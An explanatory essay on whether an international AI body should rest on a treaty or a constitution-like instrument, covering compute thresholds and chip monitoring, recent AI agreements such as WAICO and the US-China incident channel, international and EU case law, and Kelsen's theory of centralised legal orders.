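# Treaty or Constitution: The Legal Form of an International AI Body and Its Power to Monitor Compute

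## What would an international AI body do, and what have governments agreed so far?

An international AI body is a proposed organisation through which states would jointly oversee the most capable artificial intelligence systems. Under the more ambitious proposals, it would keep a register of AI chips, send inspectors into data centres and limit or license the largest development projects. A few of these proposals include complete treaty texts, but no government has signed one. No such body exists yet, and its supporters still have to settle its legal form. States could found it by treaty, as they did the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Each state would then keep its say over new obligations and its right to leave. States could instead found it on an instrument that works like a constitution, which would let the body bind governments, and perhaps companies,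 without asking each state for permission again.

The body's legal form would matter a great deal if its inspectors wanted to enter a data centre against the wishes of the owner or the host government, but it would matter little if the body only published reports.

### Why proposals start with chips

Compute is the processing capacity that developers use to train and run AI systems, and it usually comes from specialised chips in data centres. A training run is the calculation that produces a model. The model makes a prediction about a piece of text, an image or some code, then the software measures the error and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters). This cycle repeats for weeks or months.

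Engineers measure the size of a run in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single additions or multiplications of the sort the chips perform. For most language models a rule of thumb gives the total closely enough:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

A token is a word or a fragment of one. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A FLOP threshold is the amount of training compute at which a limit or reporting requirement takes effect. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk once its training has passed 10²⁵ FLOP, while California's law on frontier models, SB 53 of 2025, starts at 10²⁶. The model in the example passes the EU threshold but not California's.

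A number like 10²⁶ FLOP is useful because it can be converted into an amount of hardware. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs at best about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in a real training run. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP therefore needs about 2.9 million chip-days, or 29,000 chips working for a hundred days. With cooling and networking, those chips draw around 40 megawatts, as much as a small town. Newer chips reduce these numbers, but a run of that size still needs a large building and a large power line, which inspectors can find.

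The supply of chips is also concentrated in a few companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's leading AI chips, and only ASML in the Netherlands builds the lithography machines that print their finest layers, so a register could record chips as they leave the factory. A finished model is harder to track because it is a file that anyone who holds it can copy, and a count of the copies would be of little use after the first leak.

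Counting chips also leaves gaps, because a company can rent processors in another country over the internet without owning any. Compute monitoring therefore means tracking who holds AI chips and checking what people do with large clusters of them. Checking use is far more intrusive for a government than declaring stocks, since it brings outsiders close to commercial and military secrets. Thresholds also become outdated, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability out of fewer operations. A threshold that catches every dangerous project this year may miss some of them later, unless somebody has the authority to lower it.

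### Six functions and five legal forms

"Oversight" covers several different jobs, and a state might gladly give an international body one of them while refusing it the rest. Six functions cover the ground:

- Finding facts: inspectors count the chips in a data centre and compare the count with what the operator declared.
- Making rules: a council of member states votes that nobody may begin a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP without giving notice.
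- Revising rules: two years later a technical committee lowers that figure to 10²⁵, because smaller runs now produce equally capable models.
- Licensing or forbidding projects: a company applies to train a new model, and the body approves the run, attaches conditions or refuses.
- Deciding that a breach occurred: a panel hears evidence that a member hid a cluster and rules that it broke its obligations.
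- Enforcing: the body orders a halt to chip deliveries to that member, and the deliveries stop.

Member governments hand over a function when a shared body performs it in their place, but they keep it if they only coordinate their own officials.

Governments can hand over powers through legal forms of increasing strength. A political declaration states a shared intention but is not legally binding. An executive agreement, as Americans call it, binds the state internationally, but the president concludes it without the two-thirds Senate vote that the US Constitution requires for a treaty. A treaty commits each state that ratifies it to duties towards the others. A treaty that creates an organisation also sets up permanent organs, usually a council and a secretariat, and defines their powers. A constitution creates organs that can bind members and persons without new consent each time, under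 rules that override the members' own law.

This ladder ranks how firmly states commit themselves, not how much they commit to. The newest AI organisation illustrates the difference.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a global AI organisation at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 states, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos, signed the agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organisation with its seat in Shanghai, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The next day, Xi Jinping presented it as an answer to the call of the Global South. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called it a "natural development" of an initiative Xi launched in 2023, according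 to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

The WAICO agreement is a treaty that creates an organisation, one step below a constitution. It covers purposes, principles, functions, structure, decision procedures and membership. SESEC, a European project that follows standardisation in China, describes the organs in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. A Council takes the decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council may admit non-member states and intergovernmental organisations as observers, and set up subsidiary bodies and working groups.

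WAICO's tasks are modest by comparison. Sun and Zhou (2026), in *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作*, a report for China's state news agency, list three. First, WAICO will help developing countries build their AI capacity through training, joint research and policy exchanges. Second, it will match countries that need AI technology with countries that supply it, and encourage shared open-source projects. Third, it will support the United Nations, including the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 statement of principles on digital technology. Sun and Zhou also assure prospective members that they would remain free to work with third parties and would face no "unnecessary" constraints on their AI development.

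That assurance nearly settles which of the six functions WAICO holds. Its Council can decide internal matters, such as who may observe and which working groups exist, and its joint research may produce facts about AI in general. No published account of the agreement mentions inspectors, a FLOP threshold, licences, findings of breach or penalties. But SESEC asks whether members with little technology of their own will adopt Chinese standards in practice. If they do, China will have made rules for them through its weight as a supplier, without any vote in the Council.

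Eight more states signed the agreement at the end of July: Dominica on the 30th, and Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania on the 31st, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). After signing, a state usually still has to ratify an agreement at home before it is bound. The Standing Committee of China's legislature did so on 6 November, in a decision published by Beijing Daily as *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). Three days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China was the first to ratify, that there were 38 founding members and that the organisation was still being set up, as Yicai reported in *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026).

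SESEC's list of the Council's first 37 members does not include the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea or Taiwan. For compute, these absences matter more than the number of members. Even if the Council gained the power to track chips, most of the factories that make the best ones, and the machines those factories depend on, would be outside its membership.

### The Council of Europe and the United Nations

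An older treaty has a different purpose. The Council of Europe (2024), a human-rights organisation of 46 states, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The preamble grounds the convention in human rights, democracy and the rule of law. States outside Europe may join. The European Union signed the convention, and in June 2025 the European Commission proposed that the Union conclude it, attaching the text as *ANNEXES to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025).

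The convention obliges its parties to keep the use of AI consistent with those values and sets up a Conference of the Parties. The Conference discusses how to interpret the convention, makes recommendations and can help to settle disputes. It performs the fact-finding function only weakly, by reading what each government reports about its own actions. The convention has no rules about chips or training runs, and each party sets up its own authorities to supervise AI systems. An amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it. Parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, an exemption that would cover many of the data centres an inspector would most want to see.

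The United Nations has gone further with fact-finding, though only by summarizing research. In resolution 79/325, adopted in August 2025, the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and write an annual summary of research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The summary must be relevant to policy but cannot prescribe it, and the panel's remit excludes military AI. The Dialogue is where governments, companies and researchers discuss the findings. Its first two venues are Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

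The panel had a forerunner in the International AI Safety Report, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a political declaration on AI risk. Both groups of experts work from published research and whatever companies choose to disclose. They can tell governments what a training run of a given size tends to produce, but they cannot find out whether a particular government or company is carrying one out, because nobody has given them the right to enter a data centre or demand a count of chips, which compute monitoring requires.

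### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Any scheme for monitoring compute would need the United States and China, the two largest AI powers, but their agreements with each other are the least formal of all. Before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, where American officials proposed a dialogue in which each side would notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. The two sides adopted the idea at the summit. War on the Rocks (2026), a publication on defence and foreign policy, quotes the two governments' separate accounts. The American account announces a bilateral channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", named after President Trump's preferred term for AI, with the next exchange due by November. The Chinese account mentions continued dialogue, joint prevention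 of misuse and the principle that AI must stay under human control.

War on the Rocks classes all this as confidence-building, meaning voluntary, non-binding steps that rivals take to reduce the risk of misreading each other. One such step, the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 after the Cuban Missile Crisis, carried messages during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 and led in 1987 to an agreement on permanent centres for reducing nuclear risk. But governments can easily drop such steps. Russia announced in 2023 that it would stop sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European confidence-building arrangement. The AI channel has no means of verification or enforcement. Each government would learn only what the other chose to tell it, so no shared body would perform any of the six functions, including fact-finding. After the summit, Trump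 said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and indicated that there were limits to what he would share, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

Progress since then has been slow. In mid-November VOA (2026), the US government's international broadcaster, carried a Reuters report that the notification mechanism was not yet working and that both governments still relied on direct contact between senior officials. Bessent said the two sides would use the coming Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen to work out how to warn each other of safety problems and share methods of testing advanced systems.

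Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. According to China's account, there would be an action plan for stable relations and more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times found no major breakthrough in *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The details of the incident channel were still unsettled, as Veja noted in *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, and Trump said while in Shenzhen that he opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI.

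The meeting produced one new understanding. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. TechRadar, in *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be*, points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. They have yet to decide which operations count as major military actions, or how much human involvement is enough. The understanding is at best the outline of a rule, and the two governments it is supposed to restrain would have to settle the details.

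### The San Francisco Declaration

Four days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity, which does deal with chips. The partners were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. All ten countries belong to Pax Silica, an American-led grouping on AI supply chains that began with a declaration in December 2025. *Tech Bros and the Trump administration are building an AI empire* (Mother Jones, 2026) describes that declaration as non-binding. Pax Silica had 24 signatories by September, including the European Union, and 26 by the second half of November.

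Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the State Department's announcement. The signatories set out a shared understanding of the "sensitive technologies" and critical infrastructure that the AI supply chain depends on. The technologies include goods, software, materials, know-how and the means of producing them. VOA reports that the infrastructure ranges from ports and power to communications and computer networks. The signatories also plan to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. Five proposed working groups would cover policies that favour innovation, AI adoption in key sectors, supply chain cooperation, secure supply chain hubs, and security and resilience.

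An agreed description of what to protect is useful to governments, and any register of chips would need one. But the working groups are meetings of officials, and the text leaves enforcement with each state, as participants reaffirm their cooperation on the "enforcement of our respective policies". Each state still makes its own rules, issues its own licences and punishes its own smugglers, and none of the six functions passes to a shared body.

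The declaration also binds its signatories loosely in political terms. *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*, an article in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, contrasts it with NATO's mutual-defence treaty. The article notes that within days of signing, Australia had agreed to a dialogue with China on AI safety and governance, while Singapore's prime minister was promoting practical cooperation. Kazakhstan belongs to both Pax Silica and WAICO. Beijing still objected, with foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning saying that China opposed closed and exclusive groupings in the field.

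In 2026 the firmest control over compute comes from one government, the United States. Its Commerce Department decides which chips American companies may sell to China, revises the list, grants or refuses licences and pursues violations, so it performs all six functions for this trade by itself. In November it added restrictions on Chinese organisations that rent advanced processors in data centres abroad, which extends the controls from chip sales to some remote use. According to TechRadar, the best processor Chinese buyers can get under licence is Nvidia's H200. Bessent says they have ordered few because China is building its own chips, though he thinks Chinese producers are many years behind. If they catch up, Washington will learn very little from export licences about how much compute China has.

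## How does a constitution differ in law from a treaty?

When the US government refuses a licence to export chips, the refusal binds the seller because American law already governs American companies. An international AI body would start without such law, so states would first have to write a founding text. Whether they called that text a treaty or a constitution would matter less than one might expect. People use "constitution" to refer to three things: a text's name, the way its founders made it, and its legal function.

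A document's title is a poor guide to whether it is a treaty or a constitution. The World Health Organization's founding text is called a "Constitution", but governments negotiated, signed and ratified it like any other treaty, while Germany's constitution is called the "Basic Law". The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, "whatever its particular designation", so an agreement's title does not affect whether it is a treaty.

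How a text was made is more informative, but it can also mislead. A treaty draws its authority from the consent of states, while a constitution's authority is usually said to come from a people, acting through a convention, an assembly or a referendum. Lawyers call this claimed authority constituent power. The UN Charter opens with "We the peoples", but governments signed and ratified it. The Austrian legal theorist Hans Kelsen held that states could found even a federal state by treaty.

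The text's legal effect matters most to a company facing inspection. A constitution can bind members without their fresh consent and override their own law. Some treaties have part of this power, and one European treaty came to have most of it.

### The default rules for treaties

The Vienna Convention took effect in January 1980 and has close to 120 parties. The United States signed it in 1970 but never ratified it. American officials nonetheless accept many of its rules as customary law, which arises from what states consistently do because they believe the law requires it. Most of the Convention's rules are defaults that a particular treaty can replace.

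A treaty binds a state only if the state consents, whether by signature, ratification, accession or any other means the parties agree on. A state that signs subject to ratification need not yet perform the treaty, but it must avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Many of WAICO's founding members were probably in that position in November 2026. A state may also join with a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes a provision for itself, unless the treaty forbids this or the reservation conflicts with the treaty's purpose. For example, a government might try to join a chip register with a reservation that leaves out its military data centres.

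Once a treaty is in force, the parties must perform it in good faith, and none may use its own law as an excuse for not doing so. A government that had promised to admit inspectors could not refuse them entry by citing its trade secrets statute. This rule makes the government answerable to the other parties, but in many countries the statute stays in force and the guard at the data centre still has to obey it.

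A treaty creates no duties or rights for a non-party without its consent, and consent to a duty must be in writing. If forty states agreed to register AI chips, a forty-first could host an unregistered cluster without breaking the agreement. Likewise, an amendment does not bind a party that declines it. Suppose sixty states had banned unlicensed training above 10²⁶ FLOP, and fifty of them later lowered the threshold to 10²⁵. The run of 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the earlier example would then need a licence in those fifty countries but not in the other ten, where a developer would presumably go.

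Article 5 of the Vienna Convention applies the Convention to the founding treaties of international organisations, but "without prejudice to any relevant rules of the organization". Founders can therefore replace the defaults with stronger rules, such as amendment by a two-thirds majority that binds the minority. Article 20 also treats founding treaties differently from others. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, a reservation requires acceptance by the organisation's competent organ, so a state cannot simply settle the matter with each of the other members. Treaty law thus allows states to write constitutional powers into a treaty, and they have to agree to those powers only once, at the start.

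### How founding treaties outgrow their wording

An organisation's powers can also grow through interpretation after it is founded. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, worked out how in a series of advisory opinions, which are formal but non-binding answers to legal questions from UN organs and agencies.

In September 1948 members of Lehi, a Zionist armed group, killed the UN mediator in Palestine, Count Folke Bernadotte, in Jerusalem. The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the UN could itself claim compensation from a responsible state, since the Charter has no clause on this. In *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949), the court noted that the members had given the UN organs and special tasks, promised it every assistance, and agreed to carry out the Security Council's decisions. It concluded that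 the UN could not do this work unless it was a legal person in its own right, but added that this made it neither a state nor a "super-State". The court also thought the UN could not function if fifty-eight foreign ministries had to act together on every claim. This reasoning supports the doctrine of implied powers, under which an organisation has powers that its founding text does not mention if they are essential to its duties.

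Israel, the likely defendant, had not yet joined the UN. The judges held that fifty states, the vast majority of the international community at the time, could create a body with "objective international personality", which non-members also had to recognise. *Jural Personality of the United Nations*, an editorial comment on the opinion, pointed out that this went beyond the Charter. Article 104 gives the UN legal capacity only in its members' territory. All fifteen judges agreed that the UN could claim for its own losses, but four would not let it claim for the victim's. One of the four, Green Hackworth, argued that judges should imply only the powers an organisation needs to use those its text expressly grants.

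Under the ruling, a non-member has to accept the UN as a claimant but takes on no new duties by doing so. An AI body with most of the world's states as members could therefore claim compensation from a non-member responsible for an inspector's death, but it could not require that state to let inspectors in. WAICO has only 38 founding members, so it might not be able to claim compensation from a non-member at all.

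The next dispute was over who should pay for the forces the UN had sent to the Middle East after the Suez crisis of 1956 and to the Congo from 1960. The Soviet Union refused to pay for either, and France refused to pay for the one in the Congo. In the International Court of Justice's *Certain Expenses of the United Nations* (1962), nine judges against five found that the costs were expenses of the organisation, which the General Assembly could divide among all the members. They reasoned that if an action appears appropriate for one of the UN's stated purposes, judges should presume that the UN had the power to take it. The Charter also provides no procedure for reviewing whether an act of the UN is valid. States drafting the Charter had rejected proposals to give the Court final authority to interpret it, so each organ has to judge its own powers, at least in the first place.

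That leaves political organs a great deal of freedom, but the International Court of Justice treated consent as important. It stressed that neither force was an enforcement action and that the one in the Middle East was to enter Egypt with its government's agreement. It also observed that the Assembly's use of subsidiary bodies for investigation, observation or supervision depends on the consent of the state concerned. An AI inspectorate that rested on an Assembly resolution could likewise inspect a state only with its consent. The opinion also failed to bring in the money. Both governments kept withholding their shares, and in 1965 the other members gave up trying to suspend their votes in the Assembly, which is the Charter's penalty for arrears.

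The International Court of Justice set a limit on implied powers in *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996). In May 1993 the World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, had asked whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would break international law, given the effects on health. The judges declined to answer by eleven votes to three. They explained that organisations, unlike states, do not have general competence. Under the principle of speciality, an organisation has only the powers that serve the common interests its members entrusted to it. The WHO may prepare for the medical effects of a nuclear attack, but those effects would be the same whether or not the attack was lawful, so the question of legality lay outside its work. Arms control was a matter for the UN itself. Supporters of the request argued that the Health Assembly had adopted it by the proper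 majority, but the judges held that a valid vote cannot give an organisation a power it lacks. On the same day they answered a similar question from the UN General Assembly.

In its 1996 opinion, the International Court of Justice also described the founding treaties of international organisations as treaties "of a particular type", because they create new legal persons with some autonomy. Interpreters may therefore consider the organisation's objectives, what it needs to work effectively, and its own practice, an approach lawyers call purposive interpretation.

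This method would probably produce mixed results for AI. Suppose a treaty told a secretariat to verify members' declarations of chips but did not mention electricity records. A power to ask for those records would plausibly be implied, because it is hard to check a declaration of chips without knowing how much electricity a site uses. A power to license training runs would be much harder to imply, since the secretariat can count chips without it. And if the members had confined the body to civilian AI, its council could not extend its work to military clusters by a vote.

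### How a European treaty came to work as a constitution

European judges went much further with the treaty that founded the European Economic Community in 1957. Article 12 of that treaty forbade the six member states to raise customs duties on trade among themselves. In September 1960 the Dutch firm Van Gend & Loos imported urea-formaldehyde resin from West Germany, and Dutch customs charged it 8 per cent. The firm argued that the rate had been 3 per cent when the treaty took effect and that a reclassification had raised it unlawfully. The authorities replied that the old rate for this product was 10 per cent. Before settling the facts, the Dutch tribunal asked the European Court of Justice whether a private firm could rely on Article 12.

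The European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court, Van Gend & Loos, Case 26-62* (1963) shows how strongly governments resisted the treaty's direct application. The Dutch government argued that the conditions for direct application were the same as for any ordinary international treaty, and that only another member state or the Commission, the Community's executive, could bring an infringement before the Court. Belgium considered the matter a question of Dutch constitutional law. Germany saw Article 12 as an international obligation that national authorities had to implement. The Court's adviser, Advocate-General Karl Roemer, also thought that it imposed a duty only on states.

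The judges sided with the firm. They described the Community as "a new legal order of international law" whose subjects include nationals as well as states, and they held that national courts must protect the rights that Article 12 gives to individuals. This principle, called direct effect, lets people and companies rely on an international rule without a national statute. It depended partly on the treaty's general scheme, including the procedure by which national courts send questions to the court in Luxembourg, and partly on the clause itself, which was a clear and unconditional prohibition that needed no further legislation. A promise to "take appropriate measures" on AI chips would have failed that test.

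Maastricht University's *Van Gend en Loos case* describes *Costa v ENEL* (1964), the Court's next landmark, as the "Italian twin" of that judgment. Flaminio Costa, a Milan lawyer, held shares in an electricity company that Italy had nationalised. He refused to pay a small power bill, arguing that the nationalisation broke the Community treaty. Italy's Constitutional Court had already held that a later Italian statute prevailed over the earlier one approving the treaty. The European Court of Justice disagreed. It reasoned that the member states had permanently limited their sovereign rights, and that the treaty's rules would differ from one country to the next if each state could override them with a new statute. It therefore held that treaty law prevails over national law, a principle known as supremacy.

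*60 years of Van Gend & Loos* (Mańko, 2023) presents both rulings as building blocks of EU constitutional law. Maastricht University reports that some EU lawyers claim the Union might not have survived without them. Nobody can test that claim, but the rulings did change who enforces the treaty. Any importer could now go to court to enforce it, a job previously left to the Commission or another government.

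Judicial review of the Community's own institutions expanded in *Les Verts* (1986). The European Parliament had divided campaign money for the 1984 elections in a way that favoured parties already holding seats, and France's Green party challenged the decision. The treaty allowed the European Court of Justice to review acts of the Council and the Commission but did not mention the Parliament. The judges reviewed the decision anyway and annulled it. They called the treaty the Community's "basic constitutional charter" and held that neither the member states nor the institutions could escape review under it. The International Court of Justice had faced a similar gap in the UN Charter in 1962, but it left each organ to judge its own powers.

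National courts accepted these principles slowly and with conditions. France's highest administrative court did not begin to put the treaty above later French statutes until 1989. In October 1993 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on the Maastricht Treaty, which created the European Union. It allowed Germany to ratify, but held that EU law applied in Germany because the German parliament had approved it, and that the member states remained "masters of the treaties". If EU institutions read their powers so broadly that they in effect amended the treaty, the result would not bind Germany. The German court reserved the right to check this, and in May 2020 it found that the European Central Bank's bond purchases and a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice upholding them had exceeded the EU's powers. Each court claims the final say on whether the EU has exceeded its powers, and no higher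 court can settle the disagreement.

In 2004 EU governments signed a Treaty establishing a Constitution for Europe, with a flag, an anthem and an express clause on the supremacy of EU law. It was still a treaty, so every member had to ratify it, and in 2005 about 55 per cent of French voters and about 62 per cent of Dutch voters rejected it. The Lisbon Treaty, in force since December 2009, kept most of the institutional changes but dropped the name and the symbols and moved supremacy to an attached declaration. Voters had many motives, some of them domestic, so the referendums do not prove that the word "constitution" caused the defeat. But direct effect and supremacy had already applied for forty years without the title, and they continued to apply after the governments dropped it.

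An AI treaty is unlikely to develop in the same way by accident. The European Court of Justice had compulsory jurisdiction over a small group of neighbouring democracies, whose national courts sent it questions and usually applied its answers. A treaty between the United States and China would have nothing comparable. Governments have also learned from the European experience and can draft treaties to avoid repeating it. The EU's trade agreement with Canada, for example, expressly rules out direct effect in domestic courts. If states want an AI body's rules to apply directly to companies, they will probably have to write that into the treaty.

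### The UN Charter as a constitution

Some international lawyers, including the German scholar Bardo Fassbender, read the UN Charter as the constitution of the international community. Their case rests largely on four articles. Under Article 25, members agree to carry out the Security Council's decisions, so nine votes on a council of fifteen can bind 193 states if no permanent member uses its veto. Article 103 puts Charter duties above duties under any other treaty, and the Vienna Convention makes its own rules on conflicting treaties subject to that article. Under Article 108, an amendment binds all members once two-thirds of them, including all five permanent members, adopt and ratify it. Under Article 2(6), the UN must ensure that even non-members act on the Charter's principles, as far as is necessary to keep the peace.

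The Security Council has also made general rules. Resolution 1540 of 2004 required every state to adopt laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state groups. In principle, the Council could likewise order every state to register AI chips if it found a threat to peace and no permanent member, such as the United States or China, vetoed the resolution.

Opponents of this reading can cite the 1962 opinion in which the International Court of Justice called the Charter a multilateral treaty, though one with "certain special characteristics". Charter duties fall on states, and a Council resolution usually reaches a company only after a government turns it into national law. No court has a regular procedure for annulling the Council's decisions. Article 2(6) instructs the UN itself, so it is a weak basis for imposing duties on non-member states, and it now applies to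 very few states because nearly all have joined. Article 108 gives five governments a veto over amendments but lets a majority impose them on every other state, which fits a bargain among the victors of 1945 better than the founding act of a world community.

The European Court of Justice showed the limits of Article 103 in *Kadi* (2008). The EU had frozen the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, because a Security Council committee had put him on a sanctions list. The court annulled the EU measure against him, largely because he had had no chance to see or answer the evidence, and held that no international agreement could override the basic principles of the EU treaties. Both the Charter and the EU treaties had a claim to be a constitution, and the judges followed the treaties, which had created their court. The Charter works somewhat like a constitution among states on matters of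 peace and security, but for companies and individuals it remains much closer to an ordinary treaty.

### A checklist of constitutional features

Seven features separate a constitution-like instrument from an ordinary treaty, and founders can adopt some without the others. For example, the WHO Constitution lets the World Health Assembly adopt regulations on certain health matters that bind every member except those that object by a deadline. This power strengthens the WHO without making it a government. The EU still needs every member to ratify a treaty change, and the United Kingdom was able to leave in 2020. The features also benefit different parties. Direct effect would help an inspector at a data centre, while judicial review would protect the company that owns it.

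| Feature | Treaty under the default rules | UN Charter | EU treaties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect: do the rules reach persons and companies without a national statute? | Only where national law allows it | Generally no | Yes, if the rule is clear and unconditional |
| Supremacy: do the rules outrank members' own law? | Between states, but not automatically in national courts | Over other treaties; national courts differ | Yes, though some national courts set limits |
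| Rule-making without fresh consent: can an organ create new duties? | No | Yes, through the Security Council on peace and security | Yes, in assigned fields and often by majority |
| Judicial review: can a court annul the organs' acts? | No | No regular procedure | Yes |
| Amendment by majority: does a change bind members that oppose it? | No | Yes, but each permanent member has a veto | No, every member must ratify |
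| Restricted exit: does the text limit the right to leave? | Depends on the treaty | No exit clause | No, a member may leave after giving notice |
| Effect on non-members: do outsiders have to respect the body or its rules? | No, unless they consent | They must recognise the UN as a legal person; wider duties are in dispute | No duties for outside states without their consent |

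## What did Kelsen mean by a centralised legal order?

That checklist covers one feature at a time. Comparing whole bodies requires a common measure, and Hans Kelsen developed one in the first half of the twentieth century, which he called a community's degree of centralisation. It depends on how far the same rules apply to everyone in the community, and how much of the work of making and applying those rules has passed from the members to common organs.

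Kelsen was born in Prague in 1881. He advised the Austrian chancellor Karl Renner on the new republic's constitution after the First World War, and later sat as a judge on its constitutional court. The Nazi government removed him from his chair at Cologne in 1933, and in 1940 he moved to the United States. *Law, peace, and world order* (Rosenboim, 2025) recounts how he joined a wide debate there about what kind of world order could prevent another war. He developed his answer in *Law and Peace in International Relations* (1942), which was based on lectures at Harvard, then in *Peace through Law* (1944) and later in *Principles of International Law* (1952). His fullest account of centralisation is a chapter in *General Theory of Law and State* (Kelsen, 1945).

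### Law as a coercive order

Kelsen thought that law differs from morality and religion in its method. All three forbid murder. Morality only tells people not to kill, Kelsen wrote, while law provides that if one man commits murder, another man, whom the legal order designates, shall use a certain measure of coercion against him. A legal rule in its full form is therefore an instruction about force:

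if someone does X, a designated person ought to apply sanction Y

For Kelsen, a person has a legal duty to avoid X because the law attaches a sanction to X. A rule against murder is still valid when some murderers escape, because it prescribes what officials ought to do rather than predicting what they will do.

Under Kelsen's theory, "nobody may train a model above 10²⁶ FLOP" is an incomplete rule. To complete it, the drafters would have to add that if a company trains such a model, a named authority shall fine it or seize its chips. The theory therefore draws attention to who decides that the limit was broken and who acts on that decision, which a drafter might prefer to leave vague.

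### Where a rule is valid, and who makes and applies it

Kelsen used "centralised" in two senses. In the static sense, a rule is central if it is valid throughout the territory of the legal order and local if it is valid in only part of it. American export controls on chips are central rules of United States law, while California's SB 53 is a local one. A perfectly centralised order would contain only central rules and a perfectly decentralised one only local rules, but every real order has both. Its degree of centralisation depends on how many rules are central and how important they are. It also depends on which territory is considered, since the EU's AI Act is central for the Union but local for the world.

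In the dynamic sense, a legal order is more centralised the more its rules are made and applied by a single organ for everybody, rather than by many organs or the members themselves.

A legal order can be centralised in one sense but not the other. A king who issued a different statute for each of his provinces would be the only lawmaker, but none of his statutes would apply throughout the kingdom. Customary international law is the opposite case, because its general rules apply to every state but no common organ makes them. A treaty with a single FLOP threshold for the whole world would likewise be highly centralised in the static sense, even if each government enforced it alone. Calling such a treaty "global regulation" describes where the rule applies but doesn't specify who applies it.

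### International law and self-help

International law is decentralised in both senses. It has some general rules, such as the duty to keep treaties, but most of its rules are in particular treaties and bind only the parties. It has no legislature, no court that can summon every state, and no police. Without these organs, each state decides for itself whether another state has wronged it and then responds. In a 1948 article, *Collective Security and Collective Self-Defense Under the Charter of the United Nations*, Kelsen wrote that under general international law "the principle of self-help prevails". The injured state may resort to reprisals or war against the state responsible. A reprisal is an act, such as seizing another state's property, that would normally be unlawful but is lawful as a response to an earlier wrong by that state.

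Kelsen argued that international law is law, and compared it to the blood feud. In a society without courts, a murdered man's relatives kill the murderer, and their neighbours regard the first killing as a crime and the second as its punishment. The relatives act for the community because custom authorises them to. Kelsen called such an order primitive but still counted it as law, because it prescribes force in response to a wrong, which is all his definition requires.

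If states could lawfully go to war for any reason, war would be neither a crime nor a punishment, and international law would fail Kelsen's test. His comparison therefore depended on the old doctrine of just war, which permits war only in response to a wrong. Many lawyers thought that states before 1914 had accepted no such limit. Kelsen conceded in *General Theory* that the evidence did not settle the dispute and that preferring the just-war reading was a political decision.

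The UN Charter has since narrowed self-help. A state may use force in self-defence against an armed attack, but armed reprisals are unlawful. If a government believed that another had broken an AI treaty, it could suspend some of its own duties in return, perhaps by stopping chip deliveries, but it could not bomb the other's data centre. The Charter also centralised some enforcement, since the Security Council can order sanctions, but it did not centralise the judgment of whether a state has broken the law. Kelsen pointed out in *The Law of the United Nations* (1950) that the Council acts to keep or restore peace and need not first find that anyone broke the law.

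Kelsen considered the lack of an impartial judgment the more serious gap. When two states disagree about whether one of them broke a rule, each has as much authority to decide as the other, and neither is impartial. The state that is punished then sees the punishment as a new offence.

### Confederations and federal states

Lawyers of Kelsen's time usually distinguished sharply between a confederation, such as the League of Nations, and a federal state, such as Switzerland. The French jurist Louis Le Fur held that a federal state is sovereign, while a confederation is merely an association of sovereign states. A text from the Streit Council, an American organisation that promotes union among democracies, bases the distinction on legal form. On this view, a league rests on a treaty and belongs to international law, while a federal union rests on a constitution and belongs to domestic law.

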